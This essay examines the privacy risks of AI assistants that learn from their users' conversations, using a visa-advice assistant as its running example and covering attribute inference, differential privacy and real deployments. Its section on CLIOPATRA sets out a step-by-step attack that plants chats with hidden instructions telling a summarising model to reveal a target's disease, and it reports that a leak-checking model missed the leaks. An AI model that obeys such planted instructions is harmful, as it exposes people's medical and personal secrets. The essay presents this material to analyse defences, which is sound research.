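A negative result also doesn't rule out guesses about facts that nobody disclosed. The assistant could hide whether any particular employee is in its records and still reveal that most of the staff at one company have asked about asylum. Testing cannot limit attacks that nobody has invented yet. The main attraction of differential privacy is that its mathematical bound applies to those attacks too.

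## Guessing facts about a person from what others revealed

An assistant can work out a fact about a user that she never told it and that appears nowhere in its records, if other users who behave somewhat like her have disclosed the same fact about themselves. Researchers call this attribute inference. Unlike membership inference, which mainly exposes source users, it puts the receiving user at risk.

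Suppose 2% of the visa assistant's users are seeking asylum, and enough of them say so for the firm's software to compare their sessions with everyone else's. In 60% of the asylum sessions, but only 3% of the others, the applicant asks both whether her home country's embassy will hear about the application and whether an expired passport is acceptable. A new applicant asks both questions and gives no reason for leaving her country.

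Of the firm's 2,000 users, 40 are seeking asylum, and 24 of those ask both questions. About 59 of the other 1,960 ask them too. The new applicant therefore belongs to a group of 83 people, 24 of whom are seeking asylum, so the probability that she is one of them is 29%. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure:

P(asylum | both questions) = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.29

A further clue that is five times as common among asylum seekers as among other people would raise the probability from 29% to 67%, and a second such clue would raise it to 91% if the two were independent. Clues rarely are, because one worry about the embassy may prompt several similar questions, so the probability would rise more slowly.

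The 60% and the 3% both come from source users. The new applicant contributed only two reasonable questions, and she could not have prevented the guess by opting out of training or deleting old chats.

### Harm from right and wrong guesses

Suppose the assistant acts on the pattern by putting the asylum guide at the top of the screen and writing "possible asylum case" in a file that the firm's staff can read. The guess is right for 24 of the 83 people. Some of them may welcome the guide, but others may be filling in the form at work, beside the manager who sponsors their visa. They had chosen not to mention asylum, but the assistant has shown it on a screen their manager could see and recorded it in the file.

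The other 59 get advice about the wrong procedure and a label that could hurt them. Consulates often refuse visitor visas to people they expect to stay, so a tourist whose file says "possible asylum case" could be refused a visa if a consulate ever sees the file.

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a man who has bought bread for years and suddenly starts buying it only rarely. An analyst concludes that he probably has type 2 diabetes. Dwork and Roth point out that the man is harmed whether or not the analyst is correct.

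A guess can also do harm even when it is probably wrong. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) argues that greater confidence that someone has an attribute may be enough to hurt them. A probability of 29% is more than 14 times the starting figure, and a hostile official could investigate 83 people much more easily than 2,000.

### What language models can infer

In 2023 Robin Staab and co-authors drew attention to how well language models can infer personal facts from text. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes the work as showing that models could infer a person's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation that contained no direct identifiers. Earlier programs could also profile authors, but each had to be trained to do so. According to *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026),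 an attacker using a language model only has to place someone's text between two instructions and ask for a list of attributes.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a writer who complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall crowded before the sunset prayer, and the price of spiced tea. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening of the Asian Games. The place names and habits point to Doha, and the school memory suggests an age of about 28 to 33. A filter that searches for names and addresses would not flag any of these remarks. *Beyond PII* (2025) found that such filters do little against clues of this kind, such as a landmark that reveals the city.

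A model can infer a lot about a person from one conversation. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from a single chat, including clinical and financial circumstances. That case was not typical, but the chat was an ordinary exchange in which nobody was trying to get the person to reveal more.

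In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested whether a language model could guess people's age bracket, gender and country from their ChatGPT histories. They used the complete histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also reported their age, gender and country. Before testing the model, they removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They measured its accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lower when the model misses members of a group or wrongly includes others. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Most of the evidence for country and gender was in the first 5% of a person's history.

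The score for country may be too high, because the filter did not target statements about where people live. But the researchers used Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

The errors were systematic. The model misidentified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It placed about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations and found that it tended to assume that people who discussed technical subjects were men, that technically skilled people were Westerners, that people who wrote fluent English were American, and that people with up-to-date interests were young. A visa assistant with the same tendencies might give a Pakistani engineer instructions meant for an American passport holder.

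Some assistants already store conclusions about their users' psychology. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of the ChatGPT memory entries they examined, including one that recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. They judged 84% of entries to be directly grounded in the conversation, so about one in six went beyond what the user had said.

### Recovering a hidden profile from an agent's choices

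If the visa firm's assistant uses the guess to choose better suggestions, those suggestions can reveal the guess to anyone who deals with the assistant. This can happen even if the firm tries to hide the guess by having the assistant use it for nothing else, show no label, and write nothing that staff could read.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that infers facts about a user from their agent's choices. The attacker is an outsider whom the agent contacts on the user's behalf, such as a service provider, and can only make ordinary requests. Suppose the attacker asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the agent picks vegetarian places. The user may be vegetarian, or the agent may have picked those restaurants for another reason. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the choice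 recurs, then asks the agent to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. Another vegetarian choice supports the guess that the user is vegetarian, while a meat-heavy one counts against it. The attacker keeps only guesses that have enough support and no contradiction.

With up to 16 follow-up requests, the attack recovered the contents of the agent's profile with an F1 score of 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier method. The choice of questions mattered more than the number. On a smaller, balanced set of tests, the full attack scored 0.651, while a fixed list of about the same number of requests scored 0.281. The agent's first reply alone revealed almost nothing.

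The researchers then tested the attack on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with at most three requests per target. It averaged 0.500, against 0.180 for the best alternative. There were only 20 targets per service, the users were synthetic, and the researchers tested only facts they knew the service had kept. The result shows that these services can leak a stored fact, but not how often they would do so in normal use. Defences that altered individual replies left much of the profile recoverable. Stricter control over the whole series of requests worked better but made the agent less useful to its owner.

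If the visa assistant books appointments with an employer's personnel office and always avoids anything involving the home country's embassy, the office may infer the guess stored in the profile. The firm can reduce this risk most reliably by not storing that guess.

### Does a fact about a population breach anyone's privacy?

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the best-known argument that learning such patterns is no breach. Mary smokes, and her insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. They would have risen whether or not she had taken part in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation. The finding may also help her by giving her a reason to quit. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result, aims to rule out every harm except those that come from the conclusions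 themselves.

In the visa example, if one of the 24 asylum seekers who asked both questions had never used the assistant, both questions would appear in 23 of 39 asylum sessions (59%). The probability that the new applicant is seeking asylum would fall from 29% to 28%. No single source user therefore exposed her or could have protected her by not using the assistant.

In June 2021 ten researchers, including Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, applied the argument to the US census in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. Another group had shown that the new, differentially private census data still allowed accurate guesses of people's ethnicity from their surname and address, and concluded that the protection was inadequate. The ten researchers replied that such a guess reflects a relationship in the population and changes if the person moves house. They wrote that to call it a breach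 "is to define science to be a privacy attack". *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) similarly argues that strict enforcement of a definition of inference from 2014 EU guidance would prevent anyone from releasing any information.

The philosopher Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, defines a violation of predictive privacy as a company predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. He accepts that a study can establish a link between smoking and cancer. He objects when a company uses that link to bet on what will happen to a particular smoker, which he calls crossing the "prediction gap". A more accurate bet is no more acceptable to him, because the person can still be treated unequally.

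Mühlhoff also argues that other people's consent cannot justify guessing a fact about someone. A few million users who state their sexual orientation on a social network may be enough to train a model that predicts it for everyone else, including people who deliberately kept it private. Anyone who agrees to this use of their data is in effect deciding for others, and removing names from the training data doesn't protect the people the model makes predictions about.

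*Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) is a collection of essays on the related idea of group privacy. In one version of this idea, a group can have a privacy interest of its own, beyond those of its members. Mühlhoff prefers his own concept because it also covers a single person harmed by a prediction, even if nobody mistreats a whole group.

### Testing the two arguments

The smoking argument depends on the pattern being about people in general. Researchers could replace everyone in the study and still find that smoking causes cancer. The count of asylum questions at one employer is only about those employees. Without one of the 21, the figure would be 20 of 23 staff instead of 21 of 24, and a colleague could guess almost as confidently as before. But if 24 different people had worked there, the finding might have disappeared. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025)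 raises this problem for advertisers, who study audiences chosen because they are unlike the general public. It therefore adopts a stricter standard, attribute privacy, to deal with what a statistic reveals about the selected group.

Even when the pattern is general, the argument shows only that the study did not wrong Mary. It does not settle whether the insurer may charge her more, and Dwork and Roth acknowledge that differential privacy does not promise freedom from harm. The visa firm could fully protect the 40 asylum seekers while learning its pattern and still treat the next applicant badly.

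Mühlhoff is right that source users cannot consent for her, but they don't necessarily wrong her by being open about themselves. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, argue that people generally have no duty to keep quiet about their own lives to protect others from inference, because they can't know what a listener could work out. Organisations that hold databases don't have this excuse, since they can learn about the risks and reduce them. On this reasoning, the firm is responsible for the visa assistant's guesses.

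Mühlhoff's definition covers too much. If an applicant asks about school places and the assistant mentions the form for children, it has predicted something personal without telling her and has treated her differently, but few parents would object. He also goes too far in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, where he calls predictive privacy and differential privacy "antagonists" and suggests that industry promotes differential privacy to keep discriminatory business models alive. Abandoning differential privacy would not stop the predictions, and it would also expose the source users. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) describes a more sensible position, held by some specialists, that the risk to each contributor and the risk to everyone else are separate problems.

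Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the much more permissive view that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating a right to privacy. In his example, a man tells a friend that he is on dialysis, and the friend, a doctor, realises that his kidneys have failed. The doctor seems to have done nothing wrong. But Mainz allows that the case might change if the doctor had asked about the dialysis knowing that the man didn't realise what his answer would reveal and wouldn't want the doctor to know it. A firm that has studied thousands of sessions is often in that position, because it knows what its customers' answers reveal and they do not.

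The table applies the two main arguments to the visa assistant.

| Use | Does it breach privacy on Dwork's argument? | Does it breach predictive privacy, as Mühlhoff defines it? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling everyone that the form rejects hyphens | No | No |
| Revealing that a named applicant's file is in the store | Yes, because the answer depends on her file | No, but he counts it as an older kind of breach |
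| Giving the exact count for one employer | Yes, because one person changes the count | Yes, if someone uses it to judge a colleague |
| Labelling a new user a probable asylum seeker | No, if the pattern would be much the same without any one source user | Yes |
| Mentioning the children's form to a probable parent | No, on the same condition | Yes, if read literally |
| Comparing a user with similar applicants at her request | No, on the same condition | No, because she knows and agrees |

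Most of the disagreement is about the label and the children's form. Both are acceptable under Dwork's argument but not under Mühlhoff's definition, even though the label is plainly worse.

### Telling a helpful pattern from an unwelcome guess

The label is worse partly because asylum is a sensitive subject. The legal list of sensitive data is a useful minimum, but sensitivity also depends on who is affected and who might find out. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* stresses that a loss of privacy does not hurt everyone equally. Most applicants wouldn't mind if the assistant worked out their home town, but for someone hiding from a violent relative, the home town could be the most dangerous fact in the file.

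It also matters whether the user asked. An applicant who writes "What do people in my situation usually apply for?" is inviting a comparison with others. If she asks only whether an expired passport is acceptable, the assistant should answer that without guessing at her reasons. Wanting to help is not enough when the user hasn't asked. Rumbold and Wilson discuss Samaritans Radar, a British charity's tool that looked for signs of distress in people's tweets. Within a couple of days of its launch, people had started a petition accusing it of breaching privacy, although it read only public tweets.

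If a correct guess brings a gain *G* and a wrong one a loss *L*, acting on a guess that has probability *p* of being right is worthwhile only when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is above *L* / (*G* + *L*). Mentioning the children's form might save a parent an hour and waste a minute of anyone else's time, so it is worth doing if the chance that the user is a parent is above 1/61, or about 1.6%. If wrongly labelling someone an asylum seeker does three times as much harm as a correct label does good, the firm would need to be more than 75% sure, but the pattern makes the label only 29% likely to be correct.

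For sensitive facts, even a correct label can do harm. If it exposes the applicant to her employer, *G* is negative and no probability is high enough to justify the prediction. A more accurate model would then do more harm, because it would expose more people. This is the best reason to agree with Mühlhoff that accuracy does not excuse a prediction.

The firm often doesn't need to guess. A link to the asylum guide on every applicant's screen would reach all 40 asylum seekers, while the pattern finds only 24. It would label nobody, and the other 1,960 users would see one extra line of text. The firm can also use the pattern without applying it to individuals. If it notices that people often ask whether their embassy will hear about an application, it can write a clear answer and give it to everyone who asks.

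The assistant can ask about less sensitive facts, such as whether an applicant has children, instead of guessing. If it guesses instead, the firm should check its error rates separately for women, older people and each nationality, because a model with an acceptable average error rate could still, like the one Zaman and Garimella tested, never recognise anyone over 45.

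## Limiting what shared data can reveal about one contributor

A firm can expose the people whose chats its assistant has learned from even if it never guesses at their secrets. It can reduce that risk by removing names, releasing only what several people have in common, or adding random noise. Each safeguard is stronger than the one before but discards more useful information.

### Removing names

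The classic warning comes from the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix gave contestants the ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that someone who knew only a little about a subscriber could easily find that person's record. They used information from the Internet Movie Database, a public website, to identify the Netflix records of known users and uncover their apparent political preferences. Their method worked even if the published data had been slightly altered or the attacker had some details wrong.

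A detailed record identifies its owner because few people share the same combination of details. Suppose the visa firm removes names but keeps each applicant's nationality, occupation and month of arrival. With 40 nationalities, 50 occupations and 12 months, there are 24,000 possible combinations for 2,000 people. If applicants were spread randomly across these combinations, about 92% would share theirs with no one else. Real applicants cluster in common jobs and countries, so fewer would be unique, but those with unusual backgrounds still would be.

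Firms now often ask a language model to remove identifying details, which is less reliable than deleting a column of names. *CLIOPATRA* tested this step on 100 invented medical chats, using Clio's instruction to leave out such details. When a small Claude model wrote the descriptions, 22% still gave the person's age, 53% the gender and 49% the disease. The disease is arguably the topic of a medical chat rather than an identifying detail, but a rare disease combined with an age and a gender may be enough to identify someone.

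Removing names is still worth doing, and it is enough for the rule about hyphens. A note that still tells one person's story needs more protection.

### Requiring a minimum number of people

The firm could instead release only information that applies to some minimum number of people. This stops the assistant from repeating one applicant's story, but it doesn't protect someone whose arrival changes a total.

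Suppose the firm reports a count only if it includes at least 20 people. On Monday the assistant says that 20 people at one employer have asked about asylum. On Tuesday Farah, who works there, starts using the assistant, and on Wednesday it says 21. If her manager knows that no other colleague used it between the two reports, he knows that Farah asked about asylum. A higher minimum would not help her, because a change from 500 to 501 reveals just as much. Rounding to the nearest ten helps most of the time, but if the count goes from 24 to 25, the reported number goes from 20 to 30. A manager who can open a few fake accounts could use them to raise the count to 24 before Farah joins.

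People can also work out a count that the firm has withheld. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, where 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, even though the system suppressed that category for being too small. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That rule is reasonable for data on frustration but would be a poor one for data on asylum claims.

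### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any result. It deals with Farah's problem by making the published figure partly random.

Take two sets of records, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one includes a particular person and the other does not. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results,

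Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The constant e is about 2.718, and the inequality must hold whichever of the two sets includes the person. If ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are both zero, every result is equally likely with or without her data, so nobody can learn anything about her from the result. A larger ε lets her data change these probabilities more.

δ allows for rare failures, and it has to be very small. A procedure that published each applicant's whole file with probability 1 in 2,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/2,000. With 2,000 applicants, it would publish one complete file on average.

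The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. An attacker looks at the result and decides whether Farah is in the data. Let *E* be all the results that would make the attacker decide that she is. If she really is in the data, the probability of such a result is the attack's true-positive rate, *T*. If she isn't, it is the false-positive rate, *F*. Putting these into the definition gives

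*T* ≤ e^ε × *F* + δ

The table shows what this means when δ is zero. The last column uses the earlier example of the official who already thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a particular woman is in the data.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% | Highest the official's 20% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 2% | 33% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 65% |
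| 4 | 55% | 93% |
| 8 | No limit | 99.9% |

The firm's limit, that no answer should raise the official's suspicion above one in three, therefore corresponds to an ε of about 0.69. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula allows a true-positive rate of up to 2,981%. Since no rate can exceed 100%, this bound rules nothing out. Applying the definition in the other direction gives a limit of 99.97%, which is hardly better. An attack may still fail at ε = 8, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it will.

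The limit would be the same even if Farah's manager knew what every other employee had asked, or filled the system with fake accounts.

### Adding noise to the count

The simplest way to protect a count is to add a random whole number to it. Liu and colleagues use discrete Laplace noise, in which zero is the most likely number and each step away from zero divides the probability by e^ε. With ε = 1, the probabilities for the visa count are as follows.

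| Published figure | Probability if the true count is 20 | Probability if it is 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 17% | 6% |
| 20 | 46% | 17% |
| 21 | 17% | 46% |
| 22 | 6% | 17% |

In every row, one probability is about 2.7 times the other, as the definition requires. If the assistant says 21 on Wednesday, the manager has some reason to suspect Farah, but the true count could easily still be 20. The figure is still useful because it is within two of the true count 93% of the time.

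Even with noise that hides whether Farah asked, the count still shows that most of her colleagues did. The firm should therefore not treat added noise as enough reason to release the count for one employer.

### How repeated releases use up the guarantee

When a firm releases several results about the same people, their ε values add up. If the visa assistant published the count every week with ε = 1, the total after 52 weeks would be 52, which guarantees practically no privacy. If the true count stayed the same all year, a colleague could average the 52 published figures to cancel out most of the random error, and the rounded average would be right about 99% of the time.

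To keep the total ε at 1 for the year, the firm would have to give each week an ε of 1/52. The published figure would then be wrong by 52 people on average, too large an error for a count of 21 to be useful. Noise that follows a bell curve adds up more slowly. Under zCDP, a variant of differential privacy that engineers often use to measure it, keeping the yearly total fixed takes about seven times as much noise per release as a single release would need, instead of 52 times. Publishing less often is still the most effective step.

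If the assistant added fresh noise each time somebody asked, one user could ask 52 times in an afternoon and weaken the guarantee as much as a year of weekly releases would. The firm should instead generate the noisy figure once, store it, and have the assistant repeat it. Repeating the stored figure does not weaken the guarantee, because nothing anyone does with a differentially private result afterwards can.

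The total privacy loss over time is therefore the figure to ask for. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) argued that judging a differentially private system requires knowing both the loss from each submission and how much data a device may submit over a day or a lifetime.

### Protecting a person, not a message

The definition compares data with and without one "record", and the firm has to decide what counts as a record. If a record is a single chat, the guarantee can be much weaker than it sounds. An applicant who mentions asylum in 30 chats, each with ε = 1, has a combined ε of 30. She would also be the easiest person to notice, because removing her would lower a count of asylum chats by 30.

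The firm can fix this by counting each person once, however often they ask. If its system learns from whole conversations, the firm has to limit each person's total contribution. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) treats everything on one phone as a single record when calculating the privacy guarantee for Google's keyboard.

Even a guarantee for each user doesn't cover everything about a person. If the applicant's husband describes her persecution in his own chats, those chats belong to his record. The guarantee limits what each account can reveal separately, so a couple who both use the assistant have a weaker guarantee than either would alone.

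### Lessons that only one person has learned

Differential privacy can also suppress information that would help everyone. Suppose only one applicant has found that the form rejects hyphens. Without his data, the assistant would have no note of this, so the probability of sharing it would be zero. The definition then limits the probability with his data to at most δ, so the assistant almost never shares the lesson, even though it is harmless.

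Each further applicant who reports the problem multiplies the permitted probability of sharing the note by e^ε and adds another δ. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, at least 14 applicants would have to report the problem before the assistant could share the note even half the time. Most of them would have hit a problem the assistant already knew about. The safeguard doesn't distinguish a harmless quirk of a form from a sensitive story, because it measures only how much the result depends on one person.

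The loss falls mainly on people with unusual needs. A consulate that handles five of the firm's applicants a year might never have enough reports for advice about it to be shared, while the busiest consulate would easily have enough. For a rule about a form, a member of staff can instead enter a hyphenated surname in the form and publish a note about what happens. This has no formal privacy guarantee, since an applicant's chat prompted the check, but the note describes only the form.

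### Google's keyboard and Recorder app

Google has used differential privacy for years in Gboard, its phone keyboard, which learns from some people's typing to predict other people's next words. In each round of training, which uses a method called federated learning, a server sends the current model to thousands of phones, and each phone works out how its owner's typing would change the model. The phone limits the size of that change, to cap any one person's influence, and sends it back. The server then adds up the changes with noise, which hides the influence that remains.

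*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that more than twenty Gboard models had such guarantees, with zCDP values between 0.2 and 2, and that Google would require them for all future models of this kind. McMahan and colleagues later published values of ε for several languages, with δ at one in ten billion. The lowest ε was 0.98 for Brazilian Portuguese, with an estimated 16.6 million devices, and 8.19 for European Portuguese, with about 830,000. At 8.19, the bound in the table above is too loose to be informative.

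The difference arises because a larger population lets Google use more phones in each round and each phone less often. Small firms lack this advantage. Google typically used 6,500 phones per round for these models, more than three times the visa assistant's entire user base.

Google's newest system improves the guarantee by controlling which phones take part in training and when. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones upload encrypted training data to trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that the server's operator cannot look inside. Before uploading, each phone checks a public log that lists exactly which programs may process its data. Because the system has all the uploads before training starts, it can space out each phone's contributions evenly. In one comparison on an English model, this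 reduced the maximum number of times any phone could contribute over 5,000 rounds from eight to three.

In a live test, an English model trained this way had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use, and people typed just as quickly. Judging by the conversions that McMahan and colleagues report, ε fell from about 7.5 to about 4. Outsiders can also inspect the programs, although the protected hardware has known weaknesses. These results do not show that the approach would work for an assistant's main model, because the keyboard models that Daly and colleagues trained have at most 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while modern assistants use models with billions.

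Another Google system is closer to what the visa firm wants. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how Google studies what people record with its Recorder app. For users who have turned on "Improve for everyone", a language model inside the protected hardware sorts transcripts into topics. The system then releases only noisy totals, with ε = 1 for all of a user's data in the paper's example. An analyst can change the question, but even a question designed to single out one user would return only a noisy total. The visa firm could count asylum questions across all 2,000 users in the same way.

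### Apple's trends and published parameters

Apple adds the noise on the phone, before anything reaches the company. To learn which prompts people use for Genmoji, its feature for making custom emoji, it polls phones at random on whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them. Apple says a phone may send back the true answer or a randomly chosen one, and that hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it. Only people who have agreed to share device analytics take part.

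A simplified version shows why so many phones are needed. Suppose each of 100,000 phones answers truthfully three-quarters of the time and falsely otherwise. The false answers would make the number of "yes" replies vary by about 137 in either direction. A phrase that ten people had used would add only about five, so Apple would not notice it.

Apple uses a related method for longer texts such as emails. It writes many artificial messages and sends numerical descriptions of them to participating phones. Each phone finds the one closest to a sample of its owner's recent emails, and Apple learns only which artificial messages match most often overall. It can use those messages to test and improve its email summaries without collecting real emails.

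Apple's description of these features gives no ε, so a reader can't tell how strong the privacy guarantee is. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) gives ε = 1 and δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for an older feature that chooses key photos for albums. Damien Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* has a separate section at the end for companies that say they use the technique but publish no parameters. Harvard researchers have since started a public registry of deployments, according to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*. A firm that advertises differential privacy should be able to state its ε, its δ, whose data counts as one record, and how many releases the figures cover.

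### Clio and attacks on conversation summaries

Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, summarises groups of similar conversations but has no formal privacy guarantee. *Clio* defines private information broadly enough to include anything that could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 people. By that standard, the count for an employer with 24 users would probably be private. When Anthropic checked the system on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final summaries.

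*CLIOPATRA* describes how an attacker could get past these protections by planting conversations. The researchers attacked a copy of the system that they ran themselves, mixing invented medical chats with real public ones. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and some symptoms, and wants to learn the disease. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker writes a chat that mentions the known details, so that the system will group it with the target's chat.
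2. The attacker hides instructions in it that tell the summarising model to state the disease in the target's chat.
3. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies. The group is then large enough to survive only if another chat, ideally the target's, joins it.
4. The attacker reads the published summaries and looks for one that matches the target.

When Claude models ran the system and it held 1,000 other chats, an attacker who knew one of a target's symptoms identified the disease in up to 39% of cases. An educated guess without the summaries was right in 22%. A more cautious version of the attack named a disease for only 17 of the 100 targets but was right every time. The minimum group size gave no protection, because the attacker posed as 49 of the 50 people in the group.

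Across four model families, the model that was supposed to catch such leaks flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease with high confidence, and it gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Its stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names and that ages and genders were common information.

The attack became much harder as the system grew. With 100,000 chats and Claude models running the system, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded against two of the 100 invented patients. With so few successes, the true rate is uncertain, but *CLIOPATRA* is right that a low average is little comfort to the people the attack exposes.

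In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* announced that three outside research groups had each studied about 250,000 conversations through the system, and published the resulting summaries. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and failed, but they linked one summary to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

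Anthropic considers planted chats possible but impractical, because it reveals the period a study covers only afterwards and the chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. *CLIOPATRA* replies that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance, and that the Imperial audit did not test for planted chats. Anthropic has the stronger case for its own service. If a study samples 1% of conversations, an attacker would need to plant about 4,900 chats to get 49 into it, and any one of the target's chats would still have a 99% chance of being left out.

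The visa firm would have no such protection. With only 2,000 users, it would probably summarise every chat, and anyone willing to open 49 accounts could try the attack.

### A private alternative to Clio

Liu and colleagues designed URANIA to produce similar summaries with a formal privacy guarantee. It groups conversations using a differentially private method and drops any group whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword totals. Another model writes the summary from only the most common keywords. This model never receives the conversations, so it can't repeat one even if an attacker has hidden instructions in it.

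This protection leaves many topics out of the summaries. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics in an ordinary, Clio-like set of summaries also appeared in the private ones. The share fell from 72% at the weakest privacy setting to 8% at the strongest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Adding up the amounts for grouping, group sizes, keyword totals and the keyword list gives even the strongest setting a total ε of about 5, which is too high to limit an attack at a false-positive rate of 1%. The guarantee also covers only one conversation, not all of a user's conversations.

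Noise can help in practice even when it provides no meaningful formal guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* tested its cautious attack on URANIA with ε = 25, a value too large for such a guarantee. When the attacker named a disease, the answer was right between 15% and 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. These tests used only one attack, so they are no substitute for a small ε, but they suggest that a firm that can't add enough noise for a strong guarantee may still get some protection from adding less.

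### Safeguards for the three visa items

The best safeguard depends on how many people a piece of information comes from and what remains after the firm has removed the details.

| | The form rejects hyphens | 21 people at one employer asked about asylum | A named applicant is seeking asylum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names | Enough, if no trace of the applicant remains | No effect, since the count contains no names | Not enough, because her story may identify her |
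| Minimum number of people | Delays a harmless lesson | Fails when one known person joins | Withholds her story, unless fake accounts make up the numbers |
| Differential privacy | Suppresses the lesson until many people report it | Hides whether any one person asked, but not that most did | Almost never lets her claim through, if ε and δ are small |
| What the firm should do | Remove the surname and have staff check the form | Release only a noisy total for all 2,000 users, and rarely | Keep her claim out of anything it shares |

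## Checking that what worked for one user is right for another

Removing the surname from the note about hyphens protects the applicant who supplied it, but the note may still be wrong for the next applicant, whose consulate may want her surname exactly as it appears in her passport. If the assistant tells her to drop the hyphen, a privacy test won't catch the mistake, because the advice reveals nothing about anyone.

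A firm that wants its users to learn from each other has to weigh how much shared advice helps against how often it misleads.

### Who gains from other people's experience

ShareMem pools procedures among users while keeping each person's preferences in a private store. In the visa assistant, it would work like this:

1. An applicant's form goes through after she replaces the hyphen in her surname with a space.
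2. A language model turns the session into a note with a condition for using it, a few steps and a caution. Where the session had her name, the note has a blank marked "surname".
3. The model merges the note into her own collection, then merges the resulting change into the pool that everyone shares.
4. When another applicant opens the form, the system fetches notes about the same website first, and adds notes about other sites only if it has found fewer than five.
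5. The assistant finds in the notes which personal details the procedure needs, and looks up each one in the new applicant's own store.

In a coding test with one model, Hu and colleagues found that a user's own notes and shared notes together added 1.4 points out of 100 when the assistant had only the preferences it received at the start, and 9.5 points when it could look up more as it worked. A shared procedure seems to help most when it prompts the assistant to find out about the person it is helping.

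The gain of 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points on web navigation comes from a test with 20 simulated users and 252 tasks on recorded pages of real websites. The set-up favoured sharing. For each website, the researchers gave the example sessions to one user and the test tasks to another, so nobody had any experience of their own with the site in front of them. When they divided the same examples among the users differently, the gain shrank. These are the results for one of the four models, Qwen 3.6:

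| Share of tasks for which the user already had experience of the site | Gain from sharing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0% | +4.10 |
| 50% | +1.30 |
| 99% | −0.13 |

A first-time visa applicant is in the top row, and an immigration consultant who has filed hundreds of applications through the assistant is in the bottom row. The consultant would risk getting bad advice for almost no benefit.

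Something similar happens among people. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant. On average, the workers solved 15% more problems per hour with it. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and did better work. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The 2023 version of the study reported suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the best practices of more skilled workers, which would explain why those workers had little to learn from it.

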